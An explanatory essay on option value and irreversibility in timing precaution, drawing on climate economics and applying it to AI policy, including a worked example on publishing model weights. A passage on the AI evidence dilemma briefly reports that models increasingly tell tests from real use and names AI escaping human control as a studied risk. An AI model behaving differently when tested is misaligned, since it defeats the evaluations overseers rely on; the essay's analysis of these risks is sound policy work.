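# Acting now or waiting to learn: irreversibility, option value and the timing of AI precaution

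## The choice between acting now and waiting for evidence

Some dangers force a decision before anyone knows whether they are real. A government that cuts pollution, builds a flood barrier or restricts a technology pays straight away, and it cannot get the money back if the danger turns out to be small. If it waits, it keeps the money, but the harm may occur before the evidence arrives, and some harm cannot be repaired. Precaution here means a costly measure taken before knowing whether the danger is real. Economists have modelled its timing since 1974, first for valleys and forests that developers wanted to flood or clear, and later for the climate. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now raises the same question, with much less time to answer it.

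### The climate dispute of the early 1990s

In April 1990 delegates from 19 nations met in Washington for a White House conference on global warming. In his *Remarks at the Opening Session of the White House Conference on Science*, President George H. W. Bush (1990) described a recent television debate between two respected scientists. One thought the Earth could be nine degrees Fahrenheit warmer by the end of the 21st century. The other saw no sign of rapid change and feared that the country would impoverish itself preparing for a warming that never came. Bush responded, "What we need are facts", and asked Congress for a 60 percent increase in the budget for research on global change.

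Many of the Europeans wanted commitments instead. "Gaps in knowledge must not be used as an excuse for worldwide inaction," said Klaus Töpfer, the West German environment minister, according to *Bush Urges Caution on Pollution Controls* (1990), an Associated Press story in the Roanoke Times. Environmentalists asked industrial countries to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20 percent, and many European governments wanted at least to stop emissions from rising by 2000.

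The American government was taking some steps that would reduce emissions while it waited for better climate science. In his *Remarks at the Closing Session of the White House Conference on Science* (1990), Bush denied that the debate was about research versus action. He listed measures, including clean air laws, tree planting and the phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals, that he expected to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 15 percent in ten years. The government had adopted these for a broad range of environmental reasons, but it would not promise large cuts aimed at the climate before the science improved. It kept to this position when treaty talks began the next year, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Eases Position on Global Warming*. Supporters at the Heritage Foundation called this prudent in *Global Warming*, since a crash programme would put industry and jobs at risk for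 a danger they thought unproven.

Michael Schlesinger, one of the scientists at the conference, left thinking that neither side had based its position on a scientific evaluation, and set out to measure how urgent the matter was. In *A Phased-in approach to greenhouse-gas-induced climatic change*, Schlesinger and Jiang (1991) used a simple model of the climate and the ocean to compare two futures. In one, the world immediately begins a 20-year move to lower emissions; in the other, it begins ten years later. The delay reduced the amount of warming prevented by at most 5 percent, whether the climate was very sensitive to carbon dioxide or hardly sensitive at all. Their *Nature* paper, *Revised projection of future greenhouse warming*, concluded that "the penalty for a 10-year delay is small". Risbey, Handel and Stone (1991), in *Do we know what difference a delay makes?*, disagreed.

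The 5 percent figure is useful because it quantifies the effect of delay, which neither side at the conference had done. But it covers only temperature, and leaves out the cost of harm and the cost of cutting emissions. It also applies only if the move begins in year ten, and not if governments use the ten years to learn and then find reasons to wait ten more.

The *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1992) adopts the opposite presumption. Under Article 3, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing measures, though the measures should be cost-effective. Webster (2000), in *The Curious Role of "Learning" in Climate Policy*, showed that expecting to learn more can justify either weaker or stronger measures today, depending on the problem. He found that the most common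 claim in the policy debate was still that people should do less now because they would know more later.

### Three ingredients that make timing matter

Economists' standard test is to approve a policy if the present value of its expected benefits exceeds that of its expected costs. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, argued that this leaves out three features of most environmental problems. The costs and benefits are uncertain, some of what people do or fail to do is irreversible, and the choice is rarely now or never, because a government can usually wait for information or start with something small.

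A household with a tree that may be diseased faces all three. Suppose an old oak stands beside the house, and there is a one in four chance that its roots are diseased. If they are, the tree will eventually fall on the roof and do 30,000 dollars of damage; otherwise it will stand. Felling it costs 5,000 dollars, counting the contractor's fee and the loss of a tree that nobody can put back. A laboratory test will take a year to show whether the tree is diseased, and if it is, there is a one in ten chance that it falls during that year.

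The standard test compares felling the tree now, which costs 5,000, with leaving it for good, which has an expected cost of a quarter of 30,000, or 7,500. It therefore recommends felling. But the household can also wait a year and fell the tree only if the news is bad. Three times in four, it then pays nothing. In the fourth case, it has a 10 percent chance of paying 30,000 and a 90 percent chance of paying 5,000, which averages 7,500. The expected cost of waiting is therefore a quarter of 7,500, or 1,875, so felling now costs well over twice as much as waiting.

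Take away any one of the three ingredients and the puzzle disappears:

- If the household already knows whether the tree is diseased, it fells it or keeps it and has no reason to wait for the laboratory.
- If it could undo everything for free, putting back a felled tree or a crushed roof, it would lose nothing by choosing wrongly today.
- If the only contractor in the district is leaving tomorrow for good, the choice really is now or never, and the standard comparison is the right one.

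The ability to delay is worth something only if knowledge arrives in the meantime. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide for policy analysts from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), explains that delay gains nothing when nothing can resolve the ignorance. Economists use the term "quasi-option value" for the value of expected learning, given that the irreversible step is postponed.

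Acting at once is sometimes better than waiting. If a diseased tree were more than 60 percent likely to fall within the year, waiting would cost more than 5,000 on average, and the household would do better to fell the tree immediately than to wait for the result.

The example contains the two kinds of irreversibility that recur throughout the subject. A sunk cost is one that nobody can recover if the measure turns out to be unnecessary, like the contractor's fee and the healthy oak. Pindyck's examples are the scrubbers that coal-burning power companies might have to install and the working machines that firms might have to scrap. Irreversible damage is harm that later action cannot undo, or can undo only very slowly. The roof is an imperfect example, since a builder can mend it. Greenhouse gases are a better one because, even after drastic cuts in emissions, their concentration in the atmosphere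 would take many years to fall, and an ecosystem lost to warming may never return.

Pindyck pointed out that the standard test is biased towards adopting a policy because it ignores the chance to avoid a sunk cost, and biased against it because it ignores the permanence of damage. Which bias is larger depends on the case. The earliest models had an easier problem because they dealt with projects such as a hydroelectric dam in a beautiful valley. As Ha-Duong (1998) explains in *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices*, building a dam destroys the valley and sinks the money in one step, so both irreversibilities favour waiting. In climate policy the two conflict, because the protective step is the one that needs the investment.

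### Two meanings of "learn-then-act"

So far the household has had two choices in the first year, felling the tree or leaving it alone. Now suppose it can also hire a steel brace for 300 dollars that will certainly hold the tree up until the test result arrives. Bracing the tree has an expected cost of 300 dollars plus a quarter of 5,000, or 1,550 dollars, which is less than either of the other choices. It is therefore the best first step, even though the 300 dollars is wasted three times in four.

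Economists call this an act-then-learn problem. Someone must choose what to do today under uncertainty, knowing that later actions can depend on new evidence. The right action today depends on the details of the problem, such as what each option costs. The household compares felling the tree, bracing it and leaving it alone, and if the brace had cost 700, leaving the tree alone would have been the right choice.

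The counterpart of act-then-learn is learn-then-act, a term that can mislead. In the models it refers to an imaginary situation in which all the uncertainty disappears before the first decision. Ha-Duong defines it this way, as a benchmark for act-then-learn. For the household, it would mean getting a free and certain verdict on the tree today and felling it only if the verdict is bad, at an expected cost of 1,250. The difference between 1,550 and 1,250 is the expected value of perfect information, the most the household should pay for an instant answer.

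In public debate, however, "learn, then act" usually means doing nothing costly until the evidence is in. In the example, this plan to delay costs 1,875.

| Approach | What the household does | Expected cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Now-or-never choice | Fells the tree today | 5,000 |
| "Learn, then act" as a plan for delay | Leaves the tree alone for a year, then fells it if diseased | 1,875 |
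| Act-then-learn, best first step | Braces the tree for a year, then fells it if diseased | 1,550 |
| Learn-then-act as a benchmark | Has the answer today and fells the tree only if diseased | 1,250 |

"Learn-then-act" can therefore mean either the cheapest row of the table, which nobody can choose, or a row that costs more than bracing. The two differ by the risk that the household runs while it waits. Anyone who concludes that governments should wait because a modelling paper finds that learn-then-act has the lowest cost has confused the two. Some later work avoids this confusion by using a plainer name. *The value of knowledge accumulation on climate sensitivity uncertainty*, for example, compares act-then-learn decisions with "perfect information".

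*Learning and climate change*, an overview of research, reports a clear consensus among specialists that the prospect of learning more does not support postponing emissions cuts. That conclusion depends on facts about carbon, energy and the economy, so nobody can apply it to another danger without checking the equivalent facts there.

### Where the evidence comes from

The laboratory result in the example arrives after a year whatever the household does. This is passive learning, which Webster calls autonomous. He assumes it in his own model, where the true extent of climate damage becomes known as time passes. The assumption is convenient but often poor. Webster distinguishes autonomous learning from active learning, in which people watch how the climate and the economy develop and revise their beliefs, and purchased learning, in which they pay for better information through research.

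The most important distinction for timing is whether the decision-maker's actions affect how much evidence arrives. When they do, the learning is active in the broad sense. The household could pay someone to drill a core from the trunk, or it could hang weights from the branches and watch, which would be informative but might bring the tree down. Passive learning makes waiting look attractive, because knowledge accumulates without anyone acting. If the only way to learn is to do some of the risky activity, stopping it entirely also stops the evidence, and a decision-maker has to ask how much risk the knowledge is worth.

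### The evidence dilemma in AI policy

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats the timing of policy as a central problem, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". The capabilities of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, change quickly, while evidence about the risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may end up "entrenching ineffective interventions", and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report's introduction puts the first danger more strongly, warning of interventions that are "ineffective or even harmful". The report is a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, with an advisory panel that over 30 countries and international organisations nominated, and it makes no policy recommendations.

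The word "entrenching" matters because a mistaken rule that lawmakers could repeal the next year would do little harm, much like the brace. The fear is that a rule will stay in place after people learn that it was a mistake, so precaution can be hard to reverse. Going ahead without precaution can be irreversible too. Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot recall an open-weight model, one whose numerical parameters they have published so that anyone can copy and run it.

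Stated this way, the dilemma offers only two options, acting too early or waiting for conclusive data. The household with the tree had the same two options until someone suggested a brace. Whether AI policy has good intermediate options like the brace, and what they would cost, is an open question that the wording of the dilemma makes easy to miss.

The dilemma is also harder for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues judge the evidence robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity, so there is less evidence left to wait for. For dangers that depend on future capabilities, such as AI systems that escape human control, they had to rely on modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory. Waiting alone may not produce better evidence, because models now more often tell a test from real use, and dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Some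 people hope instead for a warning shot, a limited and visible failure that reveals the larger danger in time.

The plainest difference between AI and climate change is speed. Bengio and colleagues reviewed evidence from before December 2025, when AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In mathematics, leading systems had already reached gold-medal standard in 2025 on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. In one cybersecurity competition that Bengio and colleagues describe, an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software. More than a billion people use AI. Schlesinger and Jiang could call a ten-year delay small against a century of warming, but ten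 years is more than twice as long as ChatGPT has existed. Policymakers, meanwhile, are choosing their first steps. Bengio and colleagues found that most management of AI risk was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn parts of it into law. Some companies have already acted against a danger they could not confirm. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

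## The value of keeping a choice open

The household with the suspect oak did better to wait than to fell the tree, because felling it would have removed the chance to act on the test result that came later. Economists measure the value of such a chance in two ways, which can give very different numbers for the same decision. A two-period model is enough to define both.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced the first measure for decisions about developing wild land, and Claude Henry published a closely related result that year. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, distinguished their idea from the more general value of information. The notation below comes from Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, which compares the environmental economists' measure with one from investment theory.

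### The two-period model

In period 1, a decision-maker either takes an irreversible step, such as flooding a valley (x₁ = 1), or holds off (x₁ = 0). Someone who holds off can choose again in period 2 (x₂ = 0 or 1), but taking the step in period 1 forces x₂ = 1. The payoff is u₁(x₁) in the first period and u₂(x₁, x₂, θ) in the second, where θ is whatever the decision-maker does not know at the start, such as the value of the valley's wildlife.

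"Acting now" in this model means taking the irreversible step. If the step is the dangerous one, acting now is the opposite of precaution.

Acting now is worth

V(1) = u₁(1) + E[u₂(1, 1, θ)],

where E is the average over the possible values of θ, weighted by their probabilities. Learning makes no difference to this figure, because after the step there is nothing left to decide. The value of holding off does depend on what the decision-maker will know and be free to do in period 2:

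- **Postponing with learning:** Vˡ(0) = u₁(0) + E[max u₂(0, x₂, θ)]. The decision-maker finds out θ and then picks the better x₂.
- **Postponing without learning:** Vᵖ(0) = u₁(0) + max E[u₂(0, x₂, θ)]. The decision-maker can still take the step in period 2, but knows no more than before.
- **Now or never:** Vⁿ(0) = u₁(0) + E[u₂(0, 0, θ)]. Holding off in period 1 means holding off for good.

The first two differ only in the order of E and max. With learning, the decision-maker chooses separately for each θ before the results are averaged, whereas without learning, the decision-maker makes one choice for all values of θ. Someone who receives news can always ignore it, so Vˡ(0) is never below Vᵖ(0). Someone who may take the step later can always decline, so Vᵖ(0) is never below Vⁿ(0).

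Four quantities follow:

- **Net present value (NPV)** = V(1) − Vⁿ(0), the standard test from the previous section.
- **Quasi-option value (QOV)** = Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0), the value of learning, given that the decision-maker holds off.
- **Simple option value (SOV)** = Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(0), the value of still being able to take the step later, with no new information.
- **Real option value (ROV)** = max{V(1), Vˡ(0)} − max{V(1), Vⁿ(0)}, the net gain from being able to postpone, compared with a choice of now or never. Traeger names it after Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, whose 1994 book on investment made it widely known.

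The rule is to act now only if NPV exceeds QOV + SOV. Since NPV is V(1) − Vⁿ(0) and QOV + SOV is Vˡ(0) − Vⁿ(0), this is the same as requiring V(1) to be greater than Vˡ(0).

### A worked example: publishing a model's weights

Suppose a developer has trained an AI model and is deciding whether to publish its weights, which it could never recall. Publishing now yields a benefit of 10 in the first period. In the second period, it yields another 10 if the model is safe, an 80 percent chance, or a loss of 60 if the model is dangerous. If the developer waits, it gets nothing in the first period but learns whether the model is safe, and can then publish for the second-period payoff alone. These invented numbers count everyone's gains and losses. A firm that kept the benefits and bore only part of the loss would be more willing to publish.

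Publishing now is worth 10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = 6. Holding back and learning is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the developer then publishes only if the model is safe. If the developer held back and learned nothing, publishing later would be worth 8 − 12 = −4, so it would never publish and would get 0. In a now-or-never choice, not publishing is also worth 0.

NPV is therefore 6, QOV is 8 − 0 = 8, and SOV is 0. Since 6 is less than 8, the developer should wait, although it would publish under the standard test. ROV is 8 − 6 = 2.

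The result depends heavily on how likely the danger is:

| Chance that the model is dangerous | NPV | QOV | SOV | ROV | Better first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 13 | 6 | 3 | 0 | Publish |
| 20 percent | 6 | 8 | 0 | 2 | Hold back |
| 50 percent | −15 | 5 | 0 | 5 | Hold back |

With these payoffs, publishing at once is best if the chance of danger is below about 17 percent. Above about 29 percent, publication fails even the standard test. Thinking about options changes what the developer does today only between those two figures, though above 29 percent it still matters that the developer returns to the question later.

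A. Myrick Freeman argued in 1984 that quasi-option value (QOV) could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, replied that he had confused it with the net benefit of waiting. The 10 percent row supports their reply, since the net benefit of waiting is 9 − 13 = −4 while QOV is 6. A developer that waited would benefit from learning, but not enough to make waiting worthwhile. Arrow and Fisher never claimed that a positive QOV was enough to justify waiting. They wrote that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way".

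Fisher and Hanemann described QOV as a shadow tax, a notional charge on the irreversible step that corrects the decision of someone who ignores future learning. In the 20 percent case, a developer who ignores future learning values publishing at 6 and holding back at 0, and so publishes. A charge of 8 lowers the value of publishing to −2, so the developer holds back.

### Why the two option values differ

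The developer loses 2 by publishing now, since it gets 6 when it could have had 8. It would also give up at most 2 for a promise of the test result, because without that promise it would publish and collect 6. The QOV of 8 does not measure this loss. It is larger because it assumes that the developer is holding back. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) calls QOV a conditional value of information for this reason, and shows that it is always at least as large as the unconditional one.

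Economists took some time to agree on this. Fisher (1997) argued in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the two option values were formally equivalent, which would have let environmental economists use the much larger body of results on financial options. In *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, Mensink and Requate (2003) found flaws in the proof, and Fisher later conceded. Mensink and Requate split ROV into QOV and a "pure postponement value", the gain or loss from delay when nobody learns anything. In Traeger's notation, the postponement value is Vᵖ(0) − V(1). For the release decision it is 0 − 6 = −6, and adding it to the QOV of 8 gives the correct ROV of 2.

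Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, defended part of Fisher's claim. The two values can coincide if the decision-maker would wait in period 1 even without expecting to learn, as in the 50 percent row, where both equal 5. They differ when a decision-maker who doesn't expect to learn would go ahead, as in the 20 percent row, and those are the cases in which the prospect of learning can reverse the decision.

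Traeger showed that Mensink and Requate's formula is a special case. It assumes that waiting to learn beats acting now, and that acting now beats never acting. In the 10 percent row the first assumption fails, and the formula gives 6 + (3 − 13) = −4. An option cannot be worth less than nothing, since its holder can ignore it, so the true figure is 0. In the 50 percent row the second assumption fails. The formula gives 5 + 15 = 20, crediting the option with avoiding a loss of 15 that the developer would have avoided anyway by never publishing. Traeger's general relation handles all the cases:

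ROV = QOV + SOV − max{NPV, 0} − min{Vˡ(0) − V(1), 0}.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) describes a firm that can spend 800 dollars on a factory that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for 100 dollars now, and from next year the price will be either 150 or 50 permanently, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now is worth 300 dollars. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth 386, so ROV is 86. In Traeger's terms, about 273 of the 386 is SOV, the value of committing today to build next year whatever the price. The other 114 or so is QOV, the gain from not building if the price falls. If the factory cost less than 642 dollars, the firm should build at once, because the revenue lost by waiting would outweigh the benefit of knowing the price. Pindyck later applied the same reasoning to environmental policy,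 where expected benefits must pass a threshold before a government adopts a costly measure.

*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) makes a strong case that analysts should use ROV, because QOV ignores what the decision-maker gives up today. If the first-period benefit of publishing rises from 10 to 13, publishing now is worth 9 and becomes the right choice. ROV falls from 2 to 0, but QOV is still 8. Traeger agrees that ROV is the simpler guide to a decision, but thinks QOV and SOV together better show where the value of waiting comes from. That seems right, provided that nobody quotes QOV alone as a reason to wait. Analysts who use ROV also need to check the sign of NPV, because ROV is zero both when acting at once is best and when never acting is best.

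### Imperfect tests and permanent ignorance

So far the developer has learned the truth for certain. Suppose instead that its test catches a dangerous model with probability q and never flags a safe one. The developer waits, runs the test and publishes if it sees no flag. Safe models still contribute 8 on average, but the dangerous models that the test misses now cost 12 × (1 − q). Waiting is worth

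8 − 12(1 − q) = 12q − 4.

This exceeds 6 only if q is greater than 10/12, or about 0.83. A test that catches half of all dangerous models makes waiting worth only 2, so the developer should publish today. If q is below one third, the test is worth nothing, because even after a clean result the remaining risk would be too high to justify publishing late, so no result could change what the developer does. QOV depends on evidence that can change a decision, and research that only adds knowledge may not provide it.

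In the extreme case where q = 0, the developer learns nothing however long it waits, so Vˡ(0) equals Vᵖ(0) and QOV is zero. Uncertainty that waiting won't reduce can still be an excellent reason not to publish. If the possible loss were 100 instead of 60, publishing now would be worth −2, and the developer should not publish at all. But NPV already accounts for this risk, which will be just as strong a reason not to publish next year. A case for delay based on uncertainty is therefore incomplete without an explanation of what will reduce that uncertainty.

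The model also assumes that learning is passive and that publication is all or nothing. Hanemann noted that some of the conclusions need changing if the decision-maker can choose any level of development between none and full.

### How large the values are in practice

Few studies have estimated option value in dollars. Fisher and Hanemann (1989) did so for a mountainous tract in the Mexican state of Jalisco, home to a wild perennial relative of corn that plant breeders might turn into a new crop. They assumed a one-in-four chance that preserving the tract would bring any benefit from a new corn. Although the expected future benefits were 3.1 billion dollars from development and under 0.8 billion from preservation, the option value was 0.328 billion. Developing the tract now would be justified only if its current benefits exceeded those of preservation by at least that amount. They called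 the example partly hypothetical, and researchers had already found the plant, so the figure mainly illustrates their method.

The OECD chapter reports two later studies with contrasting results. For tropical forests in Costa Rica, Bulte and colleagues (2002) found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but that quasi-option value mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) surveyed only 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, and found that the cost of committing before learning more was over 75 percent of what respondents would pay on average. Neither result gives a rule of thumb for other problems.

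The OECD also warns analysts against adding QOV to a forest's benefits, such as timber and tourism. QOV is the gain from deciding in a better way, so an analyst who has compared acting now with waiting to learn has already counted it.

### Loose appeals to option value

People often argue for "preserving option value" without any calculation to support it. Schubert and Garfinkel (2017) make the argument carefully in *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value*. They advise effective altruists, people who use evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good they can, to be slow to make their movement political or very large, because either change would be hard to reverse. They add that being able to reverse a decision is useless if nobody can learn whether it was a mistake.

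MichaelA (2023), in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, objects to a cruder version of the option-value argument, in which people decline to do something irreversible because they "can still do so later". Delay can be better than acting now only if the decision-maker will know more later or the action will become more beneficial. These conditions match the two parts into which Mensink and Requate split real option value, which are quasi-option value and pure postponement value. MichaelA thinks the second condition usually fails because good actions tend to lose value when delayed.

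Delay can also use up options. In the release example, suppose newer models may make this one obsolete before the test is finished, leaving no benefit from publishing it. If the chance of that is more than one in four, waiting is worth less than 6 and the developer should publish now. Pindyck's business equivalents are a patent about to expire and a rival about to enter a market with room for only one firm.

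Keeping a choice open may also require many people to hold back repeatedly. Schubert and Garfinkel point out that if a group has a recurring opportunity to do something irreversible, and the chance that it does so never falls below some minimum above zero, it will almost certainly do it eventually. If the chance is 5 percent a year, the probability that the group holds back for 20 years is only 36 percent. The problem is worse if any single member can take the step for everyone.

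An option also has no value if nobody will exercise it. Some philosophers and effective altruists argue that humanity should make sure it survives even if it doubts that its future will be good, because later generations can decide more wisely whether to continue or to expand into space. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* argues that in the worst futures, people would lack the power or the will to stop. People wise and free enough to use the option would probably have avoided most of the harm already. This objection weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. One of the essays quoted in the paper grants that later generations will know more about the world, and that even a well-run future would leave some risks for them to reduce.

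The same thing can happen to the developer. Suppose that competitors or investors press it to publish, and it heeds only a fraction h of the warnings its test gives. It then stops a share q × h of dangerous models, and waiting is worthwhile only if this share exceeds 0.83. If the test catches 95 percent of dangerous models but the developer heeds only 85 percent of the warnings, it stops just 81 percent of the dangerous models, and by this reckoning it might as well have published at the start. If it can bind itself in advance to obey every warning, waiting is worth 7.4 and is again the better choice.

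## Sunk costs against irreversible damage

In the release example, the developer's only irreversible choice was to publish. Waiting meant losing a year's benefit, but the developer sank no money by doing so. Most precautions do have sunk costs, which are a reason to wait for better evidence, while the risk of irreversible damage is a reason to act before that evidence arrives. Economists have studied which effect is stronger, first for pollution in general and then for the climate, and have reached different answers mostly because of a few modelling choices.

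### When to pay for a permanent cut

Pindyck treats environmental policy as a stopping problem. A government watches the harm from a pollutant and chooses the moment to pay for a permanent cut in emissions. The stock of the pollutant, M, grows with emissions, E, and decays at a natural rate δ:

dM/dt = E − δM.

Each ton in the stock does θ dollars of harm a year. The government knows today's θ but not its future values, because technology, tastes and population change. Pindyck makes θ drift at random:

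dθ = αθ dt + σθ dz,

where α is its average growth rate, σ its volatility and dz a random shock. A volatility of 20 percent means that θ typically moves up or down by about a fifth in a year. At any time the government can end emissions for good by paying a sunk cost of k dollars for each ton of yearly emissions. The discount rate is r.

A ton emitted now does harm with a present value of θ/(r + δ − α). Ending one ton a year forever is therefore worth θ/[(r − α)(r + δ − α)], and the standard test recommends the policy once this exceeds k. Pindyck shows that the government should hold out for a higher level of harm:

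θ* = [γ/(γ − 1)] × k(r − α)(r + δ − α),

where γ = ½ − α/σ² + √[(α/σ² − ½)² + 2r/σ²].

The second part of the formula for θ* is the break-even point of the standard test. The factor γ/(γ − 1) is always greater than one and grows with volatility.

Pindyck derives the threshold from a pair of differential equations, but there is a shorter derivation. Suppose the government acts when θ first reaches a trigger level T. A dollar payable at that moment is worth (θ/T)^γ today, since the moment may be far off or never come. The plan is therefore worth (θ/T)^γ times the policy's net benefit at T, and θ* is the T that maximizes this product.

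In Pindyck's numerical example, the pollutant does 20 dollars of harm per ton per year, and the government can end emissions of 300,000 tons a year for 2 billion dollars. The harm has no average growth, the discount rate is 4 percent, the pollutant decays at 2 percent a year and volatility is 20 percent. Ending emissions now would bring benefits worth 2.5 billion dollars, so the policy easily passes the standard test, which breaks even at 16 dollars of harm per ton. With these figures γ is 2, and the possible triggers compare as follows:

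| Act when yearly harm per ton reaches | Net benefit at that time (billion dollars) | Value of the plan today (billion dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 dollars (now) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 25 dollars | 1.13 | 0.72 |
| 32 dollars | 2.00 | 0.78 |
| 40 dollars | 3.00 | 0.75 |

The best trigger is 32 dollars, twice the break-even point, so the government should wait until the benefits are double the cost. There is a 37.5 percent chance that the harm never gets that high. In those futures the government never spends the 2 billion dollars, and the value of waiting comes from that saving.

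### Where permanent damage enters

The decay rate δ determines how permanent the damage is. If the pollutant decays slowly, each ton does harm for longer and the break-even point falls. The factor γ/(γ − 1) does not contain δ, so uncertainty raises the threshold by the same proportion whether the pollutant lasts a decade or forever. The next table varies the volatility and the decay rate and keeps the other figures from the example.

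| Volatility | γ/(γ − 1) | Threshold if the pollutant decays at 2 percent a year | Threshold if it never decays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 16.0 dollars | 10.7 dollars |
| 10 percent | 1.4 | 22.7 dollars | 15.2 dollars |
| 20 percent | 2.0 | 32.0 dollars | 21.3 dollars |
| 40 percent | 3.7 | 59.7 dollars | 39.8 dollars |

At 10 percent volatility, with harm at 20 dollars a ton, the government should act at once if the pollutant never decays and wait if it decays. At 20 percent volatility it should wait in both cases, even though ending emissions of a permanent pollutant would bring benefits worth 3.75 billion dollars and cost 2 billion.

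A year's delay is a small commitment in this model, even though nobody can undo the damage. When the pollutant decays at 2 percent, another year of emissions does 100 million dollars of harm, and the government saves 80 million in interest by keeping its 2 billion. The net cost of waiting a year is therefore about 20 million dollars, while acting commits the whole 2 billion. Pindyck explains that more uncertainty always means more delay in his models because adopting the policy changes the entire future path of emissions, while inaction only lets them continue for a little longer.

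The delay depends entirely on the cost being sunk. Suppose the government could instead pay for the same cut year by year, at 267 dollars per ton, which is 4 percent of the sunk cost, and stop whenever it liked. A ton emitted this year does 333 dollars of harm, so the government should start immediately. It should pay for the cut whenever the harm is above 16 dollars, however volatile the harm is, because it can drop the policy after good news. Pindyck thought that environmental policy often commits society to future sunk costs, as the American Clean Air Act does, but he conceded that treating all the cost as sunk may be extreme.

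His result holds under several changes to the model. If the damage rises with the square of the stock, the government should act earlier when the environment is dirtier, but uncertainty still multiplies the threshold by the same factor. The factor also stays the same when the government can cut emissions in small steps, because each step is permanent. In another version, the harm per ton is fixed and the stock fluctuates at random. With small fluctuations, the government should act when the stock reaches 6.7 million tons if the pollutant never decays, and 13.1 million if it decays at 2 percent. Fluctuations four times as large raise these thresholds to 16.2 and 25.8 million.

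Other features of the model make waiting look safer than it may be. The government always knows the current harm, which changes gradually, and it can end emissions as soon as the threshold is reached. The model leaves out the possibility of suddenly discovering that the damage is far worse than anyone thought, and the 20 years a government might need to replace its power stations.

### Whether anyone would want to take emissions back

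Charles Kolstad compared the two irreversibilities for the climate in *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996). He used an economy-wide growth model in which the damage from warming is uncertain and people learn about it. Sunk abatement capital, meaning equipment for cutting emissions that has no other use, slightly lowered the best level of emission cuts today. The build-up of greenhouse gases had no significant effect. Kolstad also suggested that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it may leave more flexibility.

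It seems odd that the persistence of gases for centuries makes no difference in Kolstad's model. Kolstad represented this irreversibility with a rule that emissions cannot fall below zero, so society can stop emitting but cannot take back what it has emitted. *Option Values and the Timing of Climate Policy* (Bretteville and Aaheim, 2003) reports an explanation from the economists Anthony Fisher and Urvashi Narain that, with Kolstad's numbers, the rule never has any effect because society never wants negative emissions, even after bad news.

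Suppose, using invented figures, that the world emits 100 units in the first decade and then learns how bad the damage is. If the news is bad and the right total over two decades is 150, the world can still meet it by emitting only 50 in the second decade. If the news is worse and the right total is 70, the world has already emitted 30 units too many and would need negative emissions to correct the mistake. The rule against negative emissions matters only in the second case, where it gives the world an extra reason to emit less in the first decade.

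Kolstad's finding is therefore weak evidence about dangers with a very bad worst case. Kolstad made an exception for "catastrophic effects" in an earlier version of the work, which Ha-Duong quotes. In a related result, Dangl and Wirl (2007) found analytically that whether people can collect a pollutant again after emitting it affects the best emissions policy only if the future impact of today's emissions is uncertain.

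Sunk capital works the same way. A government regrets buying abatement equipment only if, after good news, it wants less than it still has. If equipment wears out at 10 percent a year, about a third of it is left after a decade, so a government that now wants half of the original amount has nothing to regret. If equipment lasts forever, as Kolstad assumes, that government is stuck with twice as much as it wants. According to Bretteville and Aaheim, the economists Brekke and Lystad showed in 2000 that even a small rate of depreciation reverses Kolstad's conclusion.

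Bretteville and Aaheim state as a general rule that the irreversibility of climate change adds an option value to early action if, and only if, it might later be a binding constraint. The irreversibility of investment adds an option value to waiting on the same condition. To establish either effect, an analyst has to show both that something is irreversible and that people might want to reverse it.

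### How long the gas has to do harm

Fisher and Narain came to opposite conclusions in different papers. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic Global Warming* (Narain and Fisher, 1998), they found that the irreversible stock of greenhouse gases had a stronger effect than sunk capital. They confirmed this ranking in a revised model in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Global Warming* (Narain and Fisher, 1999). But in *Global Warming, Endogenous Risk, and Irreversibility* (Fisher and Narain, 2003), they concluded that sunk capital mattered much more.

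The earlier papers model many periods. In each period, society divides a fixed income between consumption, which causes emissions, and abatement capital. Capital is sunk if society cannot turn it back into consumption, and the gas is irreversible if it does not decay. There is also a risk of a catastrophe that destroys all welfare forever. The only new information is the catastrophe itself, after which there is nothing left to decide, so the quasi-option value defined in the previous section is zero. In their theory, Narain and Fisher measured how much the best policy changes when the gas or the capital becomes irreversible, not the value of waiting to learn.

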